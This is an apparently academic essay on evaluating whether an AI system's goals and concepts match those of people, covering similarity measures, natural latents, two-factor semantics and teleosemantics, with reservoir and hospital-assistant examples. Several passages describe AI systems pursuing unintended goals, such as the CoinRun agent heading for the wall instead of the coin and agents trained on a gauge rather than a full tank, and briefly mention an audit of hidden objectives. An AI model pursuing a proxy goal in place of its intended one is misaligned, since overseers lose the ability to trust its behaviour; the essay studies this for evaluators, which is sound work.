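Neuroscientists had a version of the same problem, because nobody knows which unit in a computer model corresponds to which channel in a recording of a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, offered a solution that is close to Laakso and Cottrell's and is now widely used. The method has four steps:

1. Present the same n items to both systems, and record the patterns of activity x₁, …, xₙ in one and y₁, …, yₙ in the other.
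2. Within each system, calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of items. One option is the straight-line distance, D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.
3. List the m = n(n − 1)/2 distances from each system in the same order.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two lists, often using only the ranks of the distances.

If δₖ is the difference between the ranks of pair k in the two lists, and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

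ρ = 1 − 6 Σₖ δₖ² / (m(m² − 1)).

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a table of distances between patterns of activity leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can use it to compare an animal's cortex with a layer of a network. Such comparisons call for caution if content is identified with conceptual role, because the distances also leave out what each pattern goes on to cause.

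Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the other common measure. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, its linear version is the usual choice in machine learning, in a literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods". It compares similarities instead of distances:

1. Subtract a system's average pattern from each of its patterns, so that x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − x̄.
2. For every pair of items, calculate K(i, j) = x̃ᵢ · x̃ⱼ, which is positive if the two patterns differ from the average in the same direction and negative if they differ in opposite directions.
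3. Calculate L(i, j) for the other system in the same way.
4. Compare the two tables using the formula

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²),

where each sum covers all values of i and j. The result is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

A high value can be misleading if a network has many more units than the researchers have items. Patterns of random activity across thousands of units are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two such networks look alike. With 1,000 items and 4,096 units in each network, unrelated random activity would give a CKA of about 0.80. Researchers can correct for this, and can also compare the score with the one they get for shuffled items.

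Neither measure can detect a reflection. Suppose one unit in a network has a value of 1 for actions that help someone, 0 for neutral actions and −1 for actions that harm someone, while a unit in a second network has the opposite values. K(help, harm) is 1 × (−1) = −1 in the first network and (−1) × 1 = −1 in the second. All the other entries match too, so the CKA is 1, and the distances are also identical. If each network chooses the action for which its unit has the highest value, the first helps people and the second harms them.

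### Exchanging help and harm

A less extreme example shows what happens to the scores when two systems differ detectably. The table gives the distances between four concepts in system A. System B is the same except that "help" and "harm" have swapped positions. In system C, "cup" and "plate" are swapped instead.

| Pair | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| help–harm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
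| cup–plate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| harm–cup | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| help–cup | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| help–plate | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| harm–plate | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Rank correlation with A | 1 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

Only four of B's distances differ from A's, and each moves by one rank. The sum of the squared differences is therefore 4, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.89.

An evaluator who accepted any score above 0.8 would accept B and reject C, even though a household robot that confused helping with harming could be very dangerous, while one that confused cups with plates would only be a nuisance. B scores higher than C because "help" and "harm" have similar distances to everything else in A. This is common for opposites in models trained on text, because they occur in similar sentences.

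Adding more concepts makes the problem worse. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and exchanging "help" and "harm" can change at most 196 of them, or about 4%, so the correlation could be very close to 1.

An evaluator could check whether two concepts have been exchanged by trying other pairings. If she pairs A's "help" with B's "harm" and A's "harm" with B's "help", the correlation rises from 0.89 to 1, which should make her suspect an exchange. This wouldn't work for the network with reversed values, since its distances are the same under either pairing.

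Even a confirmed exchange might be harmless. If the part of B that makes decisions is also reversed, so that it seeks the pattern A avoids, B will treat people just as A does. The evaluator can't determine this from the score, because it doesn't measure how the systems later use the patterns.

For the same reason, a high similarity score is poor evidence of shared goals. A poisoner needs to know what dose is lethal, and could have almost the same concept of a lethal dose as a pharmacist who wants to avoid giving one. The earlier example, in which outcomes were exchanged without changing a decision-maker's choices, showed that a goal's role doesn't fix its content. Similarity scores have a different limitation, since two systems can agree closely about how outcomes are related and still aim at different ones.

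### Comparisons between models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as AI models improve, their internal representations become more alike because the models all approximate the same reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more similar to each other. They also compared language models with vision models by giving the language model a caption and the vision model the matching picture, then measuring what fraction of each item's nearest neighbors were the same in both. Better language models shared more neighbors with the vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot or a little.

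*The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a later test by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of accidental correlations grows as models get larger. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. More modest, local similarities remained, so models may still tend to represent the same items as close neighbors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also argues that no measure of this kind can determine content, since two models could have a state in the same position whether that state represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses.

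*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more striking evidence of a shared structure. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text. The researchers trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. The system had to rely on the overall arrangement of the embeddings, as someone might match two unlabeled maps of a country by the shape of its coast. Its translations had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, depending on the pair of models, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In some tests, it correctly matched every one of more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings.

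This is hard to explain as an accident of large networks, since accidental correlations wouldn't let anyone identify particular texts. It suggests that meanings in text embeddings are rarely arranged so symmetrically that they could all be swapped at once without detection. But the models all learned from large collections of human writing, so the result doesn't show that a system with a very different history would have the same structure. We also can't infer much about any one concept from an average. A translator could do well on thousands of passages while systematically confusing a few that differ only in whether a patient agreed freely.

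### Comparisons with people

Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared models with people on a task in which the subject picks the odd one out of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a hammer. They collected 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects from a language model and a model that also handled images, and used them to place each object in a space of 66 dimensions. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgments, such as animals, food and tools. The objects' positions also partly matched activity in several areas of the human brain.

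But other results show that making models bigger isn't enough to give them human-like structure. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2023 that the size and architecture of vision models made almost no difference to how well they matched human odd-one-out judgments. The training data and objective mattered much more. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models didn't capture all the levels at which people organize objects, from fine distinctions between breeds to broad ones such as living and nonliving. The researchers trained one model to imitate human judgments and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models matched people better at several levels and handled unfamiliar images better.

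Objects are an easy case in one respect, since people largely agree about which ones are alike. There seem to be far fewer studies of moral concepts. In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues found that a language model's representations of actions varied along a direction that roughly matched people's ratings of whether one should do them. They then used this direction to steer another model away from toxic text. Nothing about the geometry marks either end of the direction as good, so the researchers relied on the human ratings to tell which end was which.

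Dillion and colleagues (2023) asked a version of GPT-3.5 to rate 464 moral scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95 with average human ratings. A system could get such a score while making serious errors in a small class of cases, as system B does. The study also compared answers rather than decisions.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) is closer to what an evaluator needs because it connects similarity with choices. Agents picked actions from written descriptions and received rewards based on human moral judgments. Agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's learned the values faster and chose fewer bad actions while learning. This makes sense because an agent that has learned that one act of betrayal is bad will avoid others only if it sees them as similar. The agents still had to learn from the rewards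 which actions to prefer. If the rewards had been reversed, the same human-like representations would presumably have helped them learn to do harm.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what must be true of one agent's concept to guarantee that it has a counterpart in another agent's model, however that model works inside. They don't measure how alike two systems are.

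They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable, which is something the agent infers without observing it directly. The first two conditions below apply to both agents, and the third applies only to Alice's latent variable, Λ:

1. *Agreement.* Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
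2. *Mediation.* Each agent's latent variable fully explains the connection between the observations, so that someone who knows its value can learn nothing more about one observation from the other. For Alice, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
3. *Redundancy.* Either observation is enough by itself to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable is "natural" if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, then Bob's determines it, whatever Bob's is. This is because Bob's variable explains the whole connection between the observations, so it must contain any information found in both of them. By redundancy, the value of Alice's variable is found in both, so Bob's variable must contain it.

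They also prove that, given agreement and mediation, nothing weaker than redundancy would guarantee that Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's. Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of X₂.

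Their examples include the temperature of a gas. We can estimate the temperature from a small region of the gas. Once we know it, learning the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in that region adds almost nothing to what we know about the molecules in a distant region. So anyone who can fully explain how the two regions are related must have information about the temperature, even if their theory has no word for it.

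The conditions seldom hold exactly, but the theorem allows for small errors. Suppose a reservoir tank is equally likely to be full or empty and has two gauges, each independently wrong 1% of the time. A single reading then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the tank (a fair coin toss has one bit). By Wentworth and Lorell's formula, the uncertainty left by Bob's latent variable is at most twice that, or about 0.16 bits. An engineer could therefore be fairly confident that any agent that fully explained the connection between the gauges had information about whether the tank was full.

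This result is stronger than a similarity score because it is a guarantee and doesn't depend on how the other agent's network arranges its activity. It also suits narrow content, since the observations can be signals inside the system. Two duplicate reservoir agents have the same models of their readings, so neither agent's natural latent variables distinguish H2O from XYZ.

However, the guarantee is only that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's concept, and Bob may not have a separate concept for it. If he stores all the readings from one gauge, for example, he has the information only in the sense that someone could calculate it from his records. When both agents' variables are natural, each variable determines the other, which is closer to having the same concept.

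Many concepts don't have a natural latent variable behind them. Consent, for example, isn't a natural latent of the hospital's signed forms and nurses' notes. It fails redundancy because a form doesn't determine whether the patient really consented. It also fails mediation because a form and a note can be related in other ways, such as when both mention the patient's poor hearing. The nurse and the assistant might still have similar concepts of consent, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

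Agreement can also fail when circumstances change, as the definition of death shows. Before ventilators, doctors could observe either the heart or the brain and reach the same conclusion about whether a patient was dead. Death therefore came close to satisfying redundancy, and a model that had learned only from those patients could have agreed with every doctor about them. With ventilators, the two observations could lead to different conclusions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latent variables to find concepts that will survive a change of theory. That seems right as long as the relationship between the old observations stays the same.

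The theorem also implies nothing about what either agent wants. An agent that keeps its tank full and one that keeps it empty both need to know how full the tank is, and the same latent variable would work equally well for both.

### Similar enough for what?

Similarity between concepts isn't transitive the way sameness is. If A's concept is the same as B's, and B's is the same as C's, then A's is the same as C's. But if the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and between B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28.

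Small changes can add up when engineers retrain a system repeatedly. Suppose the hospital compares each new version of its assistant with the one before and finds a correlation of 0.99 every time. After ten rounds, the correlation between the newest version and the original could in principle have fallen to about 0.15. Real changes are unlikely to accumulate so consistently in one direction, but the hospital can easily detect such drift by also comparing each version with the original.

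Even if the hospital compares a system with the original, it still has to decide what score is high enough, and the numbers alone don't help. Systems B and C showed that a dangerous difference can lower the score less than a trivial one. Fodor and Lepore explain that this happens because things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. People make zircons to resemble diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with a zircon. Part of what minds are for is telling a landscape with a tiger in it from the same landscape without one, though the two may look very much alike.

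They argue from such examples that similarity can never replace sameness in a theory of meaning. If "dead" meant only something similar to being dead, it might apply to a dying man in a coma. The same problem arises for goals, since outcomes similar to a full tank include a nearly full tank and perhaps an empty one with a faulty gauge.

A holist can reasonably reply to part of this that each system's concept has its own exact content, with definite success conditions, and that similarity is used only to compare systems. "Dead" would then have an exact meaning for each speaker, and two speakers' meanings would usually be close. But when the assistant's concept is close to the nurse's but not the same, the evaluator still has to know which patients the two concepts classify differently.

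She can answer that only if she has a purpose in mind. Whether the assistant distinguishes a refusal from a patient's failure to reply may not matter for scheduling, since it shouldn't book the procedure in either case, but it matters a lot for deciding whether to ask again. So a sensible threshold would apply to particular distinctions and be strictest where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Adding tests of use

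Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how researchers who use representational similarity analysis can draw incorrect conclusions about mechanism. The hospital could easily make this mistake if nearly all its consenting patients also sign a form, because a network that tracks signatures would score as highly similar to one that tracks agreement. Here too, the remedy is to include patients who signed without agreeing or agreed without signing.

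Testing whether the system uses the distinctions that the geometry reveals would also help, and this again requires changing its activity. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural, and the model became worse at choosing the right verb form.

Researchers could also test whether two systems with similar-looking concepts use them in the same way. They would first find a translation between the systems' patterns of activity, using concepts unrelated to the goal. They would then translate one system's pattern for a harmful action and insert it into the other system while it was considering a harmless one. If the second system drops the action, it treats the pattern as a reason against acting, as the first does. If it becomes more likely to choose the action, the two systems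 may represent help and harm in very similar ways but have opposite goals. The translation would have to be accurate for concepts it hadn't been fitted to, or a failure would be hard to interpret.

Nobody can transfer a nurse's brain activity into a hospital assistant, so comparing the two has to rely on their decisions. The evaluator could ask nurses to judge pairs of cases, such as a patient who signed without understanding and one who understood but hadn't signed yet. She could then check whether the assistant's activity separates the cases that nurses treat differently, and see which procedures it books. If the activity separates them clearly but the assistant books the same procedure for both patients, it has information much like the nurse's but isn't using it in its decisions.

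## Theories that combine internal role with external reference

Two-factor theories give each state both an internal role and an external reference. The internal role isn't enough because which liquid the reservoir agent's goal concerns, and which tank each of its modules is filling, depend on pipes and cables. An evaluator can't learn these facts by comparing two systems' concepts and how they use them, however closely she does it.

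### Two factors and two jobs

Block traces contemporary conceptual role semantics to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field. Field's 1977 paper already combined conceptual role with reference. Reference alone can't distinguish "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus", since both names refer to Venus, yet someone who doesn't know this can be sure that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is. On Field's test, two sentences have the same role for a thinker if she would be equally confident of both whatever else she learned, so the two names differ in role. Reference then helps determine whether what she thinks is true.

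In 1982 Colin McGinn connected the two factors with two reasons for talking about beliefs. One is to explain what someone does, which depends on how she represents things. The other is to treat her beliefs as true or false, which lets other people learn about the world from them. If a colleague believes that the last train leaves at nine, the role of her belief explains why she puts on her coat at half past eight. Someone else who wants to catch the train needs to know which one she means and whether she is right.

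Block's 1986 version combines a short-armed role, which ends at the skin, with an external factor that relates a representation to things in the world. He gives priority to the role because it helps determine how the representation gets its reference. Pitt counts Loar's pairing of psychological and social content as another two-factor theory. Pitt objects that Loar's two contents can contradict each other, but this objection doesn't affect Block's theory, since a role is not a second claim about the world.

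On these theories, a goal's internal role would explain which means a system chooses and what it does when those means fail, while its external reference would determine what counts as achieving the goal.

### Four ways to compare two goals

The table compares pairs of goals from the earlier examples.

| | Same reference | Different reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same role** | The reservoir agent's goal before and after the town moves its weights to a new computer | The goals of the reservoir agents trained on H2O and on XYZ |
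| **Different role** | The nurse's and the hospital assistant's goals of acting only with consent | The goals of an agent with a spectrometer, trained on H2O, and of the simpler agent trained on XYZ |

The top right cell assumes that Putnam's account of "water" applies to the agents. The bottom left cell assumes that Burge is right and that the assistant can have the ordinary concept of consent without fully understanding it.

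An evaluator who knew only the roles would correctly expect the two agents in the top right to send the same commands, but she wouldn't know that a tank of XYZ is a success for one and a failure for the other. If she knew only the references, she would report that the assistant has the same goal as the nurse, and the hospital would get no warning about how the assistant treats admission forms.

In the bottom-right cell, both towns say that their agent fills the tanks with water. The evaluator could tell from the roles alone that only the agent with the spectrometer would notice a change of supply, but not that the other town's tanks already hold XYZ. If she knew only the references, she could tell which liquid each agent aims at, but not which agent could detect the wrong one. She needs both factors to identify even the top-left cell, because two goals with the same role could belong in either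 column.

Overlooking the role is probably a worse mistake than not knowing the reference, because it leaves a person with a reassuring description of the goal and little reason to look further. A person who doesn't know the reference can still test the liquid.

### What keeps the factors together

If internal role and external reference are independent, any role could in principle go with any reference. A state could then have the role of "water", so that the thinker looks for the stuff when thirsty and expects it to fall as rain, but refer to the number four. Fodor raised this problem in *Psychosemantics*, and he and Lepore later pressed it against Block.

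Nobody thinks this happens, but a two-factor theory is incomplete until someone explains why it can't. Without that explanation, the theory leaves open the possibility that the reservoir agent watches its gauge, opens its valves and stops at "full", all in pursuit of a goal whose success depends on arithmetic.

A causal theory of reference would exclude the number four, since numbers don't set off sensors, but it wouldn't exclude every wrong candidate. If all the liquid the agent has ever handled came through the north pump, its state is causally connected to water, to liquid from the north pump and to a voltage in the gauge. The state's internal role helps to choose among these. An agent that would switch to the south pump when the north one broke down isn't aiming at liquid from the north pump.

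Block's account of how reference gets fixed suggests a general answer along these lines. Let r be a state's role, c its context, and F the correct theory of reference, whatever that turns out to be. Then

reference = F(r, c).

For a role that involves thirst and rain, F never returns a number, so the mismatch can't arise.

But if we hold the role constant and vary the context, F gives one reference for each context. That is very close to Fodor's function, so Block's answer commits him to a function of Fodor's kind for every role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Block calls Fodor's view the "mapping theory".

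The two theories still differ, because different roles can produce the same function. Suppose two agents accept the same liquids, but one reads its three sensors in turn and the other reads them all at once. Their goals could have the same reference in every context, but the agents might respond differently when a sensor fails. Unlike Fodor's theory, Block's also offers some help in finding the function, because an engineer can study a role.

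She would still need F, and F may change which cells of the table the examples belong in. The simple reservoir agent, unlike Oscar, has no policy about kinds of liquid. If that difference matters, F returns "anything with the right readings" for both training histories, and the two agents move from the top right cell to the top left, as long as they control the same tanks. The modules for the north and south tanks are a safer example of the same role with different references, since each module's goal concerns whichever tank its cable leads to.

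On this answer, role and context determine reference, so reference is no longer an independent factor. This is a real concession to Fodor and Lepore, but an evaluator loses nothing by it, because role and context are the two things she can investigate.

### The case for dropping the internal factor

Another way to avoid the objection is to keep only the external factor. Cappelen and Dever come close to this in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units and roughly 150,000 connections, but she still doesn't know.

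Cappelen and Dever think that a system's content depends on its history and surroundings, so Lucie won't find it by examining the system's insides. Similarly, nobody could find out why a banknote is valuable by examining its threads and molecules, because its value depends on how people treat it. A programmer's wishes aren't enough to determine content either. Suppose a network makes a red light blink when a car's camera picks up a stop sign, and its programmer decides, without changing the code, that the light should signal giraffes. It would be odd to conclude that the network now detects giraffes but does so very badly.

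Philosophers built their theories of broad content around people, however, and some rely on facts that machines lack, such as having ancestors who needed to spot snakes. Cappelen and Dever propose removing what is peculiar to people while keeping enough detail for the theories to be informative. To choose between the resulting theories, they adapt Timothy Williamson's principle that the right theory of reference maximizes the speaker's knowledge. Williamson imagines a man who thinks he can read character in faces. The man attributes various traits to the woman in front of him and is wrong about all of them, but someone in New Zealand happens to have them all. Williamson argues that the man's word "she" still refers to the woman in front of him, because seeing her gives him some knowledge of her, while face-reading gives him no knowledge of anyone. For AI systems, Cappelen and Dever would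 instead maximize the knowledge of the people who interpret them.

This suits a credit score, which people use to find something out. When interpreters attribute a goal, they mostly want to know what the system will do, so they have reason to prefer contents that fit the goal's role in the system. Cappelen and Dever allow for this. They accept that internal states may partly determine content, and they appeal to the function of the network's states when they explain how it applies "high risk" to Lucie.

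In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that it is contingent which theory of content is true of a language. On their view, names refer through their causal history partly because speakers judge that they do. In a community that ignored this history and never deferred to experts, words might get their content from what is inside each speaker. This is close to Block's position, since on both views the thinker's own dispositions help determine how much the surroundings count.

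Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks they may overstate this. A creature might need some relation to its environment to have any thoughts, even if internal facts then settle which of its symbols have the same meaning. If so, an isolated network would have no content, but a network with sensors or training data could have contents that depend largely on their internal role.

The boundary between the factors is also less clear for machines. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a database that a system regularly consults is part of the system. If the hospital's consent policy is part of the assistant, editing the policy changes the assistant's internal role, and two assistants with identical weights but different policies are not duplicates. If the policy is outside the assistant, the same edit changes only the context.

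### Goals that people have no words for

If content depends on a system's own history and surroundings, it may not match ours. Cappelen and Dever call content that people lack "alien". They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather, traffic and court rulings to learn why people in one community are dying younger. It identifies a cause that is not disease, violence or anything else we have a category for. A map-making system that can revise its own methods might go further and eventually produce things nobody would recognize as maps.

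Eklund separates three possibilities. In the first and mildest, a system has ordinary predicates with strange extensions, like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. In the second, the system's representations have parts that are not names, predicates or anything else familiar. In the third, the representations have no truth conditions. Eklund would reserve the word "alien" for the second and third.

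The examples already include goals of the first kind. "Full of any liquid with these values for density, conductivity and clarity" describes a category for which English has no single word, though an engineer can spell it out. The third possibility would be far harder to deal with. Cappelen and Dever imagine an economic system whose contents are probability distributions over strategies in certain games. A goal with that sort of content might have no success conditions, even though the system could come closer to it or further from it.

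Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to cope when a system has a content that we lack. We can find a content of ours that plays a similar role, much as "I am in pain" can stand in for "ouch", or we can acquire the system's content by adopting a new word for it. Adopting a word does not guarantee that we acquire the content, however. An evaluator could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", and then report that the system prefers gloobish loans. Her report would be true, but it would not help her predict which loans the system will approve. She needs "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, and Cappelen and Dever admit that it is unclear what relation to the system would achieve this.

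This problem affects whether a system can follow instructions. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and a system without the concept of harm can't follow it as stated. Cappelen and Dever propose checking whether the system has a concept whose content depends on facts about human flourishing. That would be useful, but a poisoner can have the same concepts as a pharmacist, so the evaluator would also have to examine the concept's role in the system's choices.

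### What training selected a goal for

Causal theories of content have trouble explaining mistakes, such as when a badly lit horse triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes the solution offered by teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on its function. On Ruth Millikan's version, evolution kept the state because it helped animals respond to dogs, so triggering it in response to a horse is an error.

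For an AI system, training can take the place of evolution. If an internal state steers a network toward an outcome, and training preserved that state because the outcome earned reward, then the outcome is the goal's content. The theory allows for failure, since an agent that training selected for filling tanks fails if a faulty gauge makes it stop while the tank is empty.

Patrick Butlin argued in 2022 that whether a system is an agent depends on how it was trained. In supervised learning, a network learns to give better answers to one input at a time. Reinforcement learning also depends on how an output affects later inputs, so a system can learn to do something now for the sake of what follows. Butlin concluded that systems trained by reinforcement are agents and that those trained only by supervised learning are not. On this view, the bank's credit-scoring network wouldn't have the goal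 of identifying risky borrowers, even if it identified them reliably.

A training history usually fits several goals, though. Suppose engineers at one site compute an agent's reward from the gauge, while engineers at another site rely on an inspector who looks into the tank. Call the two reward functions R₁ and R₂. If the gauge never fails during training and the inspector never errs, then

R₁(e) = R₂(e) for every training episode e.

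If the agents also start with the same weights, meet the same conditions and make the same random choices, every adjustment will be the same, and so will the final weights.

A teleosemantic theorist could say that training selected the first agent for a "full" reading and the second for a full tank. But the only relevant difference between their training histories is what the reward would have been in an episode that never took place. It seems strange for this to give the agents different goals, but if it doesn't, nothing in either history favors the tank over the gauge. The same problem arises for the coin and the wall beside it in the CoinRun agent's training.

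Even a history that fits only one reward function may not reveal the goal. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank's program that first learns to spot loans that borrowers won't repay. Its programmer then scores it by the money its mistakes cost, and finally by the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, and the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application.

Cappelen and Dever find the obvious answer unsatisfying, which is that the program looks for loans that will improve the bank's health, since training selected it for that. If a human adviser gave the same answer, we would think he was withholding the property he really looks for. The bank's health is his reason for looking for that property. They add that a program might revise its own scoring rule, and then even the programmer wouldn't know what training had selected it for.

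Cappelen and Dever are externalists, but an internalist can use the example to argue that the goal that teleosemantics assigns to a system may not guide what the system does next. Evolution presumably gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, but plenty of people are happy with sweetener. Likewise, anyone who predicted the CoinRun agent's behavior from its reward would have wrongly expected it to go to the coin.

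The reply is stronger still for a system with no training. Suppose an engineer generates weights at random and happens to get an exact copy of the reservoir agent. Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. He holds that Swampman would acquire settled content only as he learned from success and failure. If the copy's weights were frozen, it would never learn, so on Shea's view its states might never have settled content. It would still fill the tanks, and the town would still predict its behavior in the same way.

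Teleosemantic theorists have two answers. They can say that the CoinRun agent did have the goal of reaching the coin but pursued it badly in abnormal conditions, like an animal moved to the wrong habitat. This saves the theory but makes it less useful to evaluators, who worry about abnormal conditions. Alternatively, they can look more closely at how the rest of the system uses the state. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends this, and suggests tracing a network's internal mechanisms to find which components respond to a state and what they do with it. This approach is more promising, but it brings an internal factor back into the theory.

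### When the training history is on record

The developers of a neural network may have its training data, its reward code and copies of its weights from many stages of training. Nobody has a full record of how the human mind evolved or of any person's childhood, so an evaluator with access to all this material could do things that are impossible with people.

She could search for episodes in which different outcomes would satisfy two candidate goals, such as when the gauge stuck while the tank was empty, and see which outcome earned the reward. She could compare saved copies of the weights to find out when a goal state first appeared and what training was rewarding then, which might differ from what keeps the state in place now. She could also repeat the training with one thing changed, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few of the levels.

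Repeating the training produces a different agent, so it shows what training of that kind tends to produce but doesn't directly test the agent the town already has. The evaluator can't use records to distinguish between goals that earned the same reward in every episode, but she can learn from them that the rewards were the same, which she would otherwise have to guess.

In practice, many evaluators lack these records because developers often keep training data and weights private. An outsider who can only question a system, like the unsuccessful team in the audit that Marks and colleagues organized, is in much the same position as someone trying to understand another person.

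Suppose the hospital does have complete records of the 50,000 decisions its assistant made in training. In twelve of them, a patient had signed a form without really agreeing, and the assistant lost reward if it booked the procedure. This is good evidence that training favored consent over signatures. But an assistant that looked only for signatures could have decided the other 99.976% of cases correctly, so the penalty may have been too small to change what it learned. To find out, the evaluator has to test the current version on a case like those twelve.
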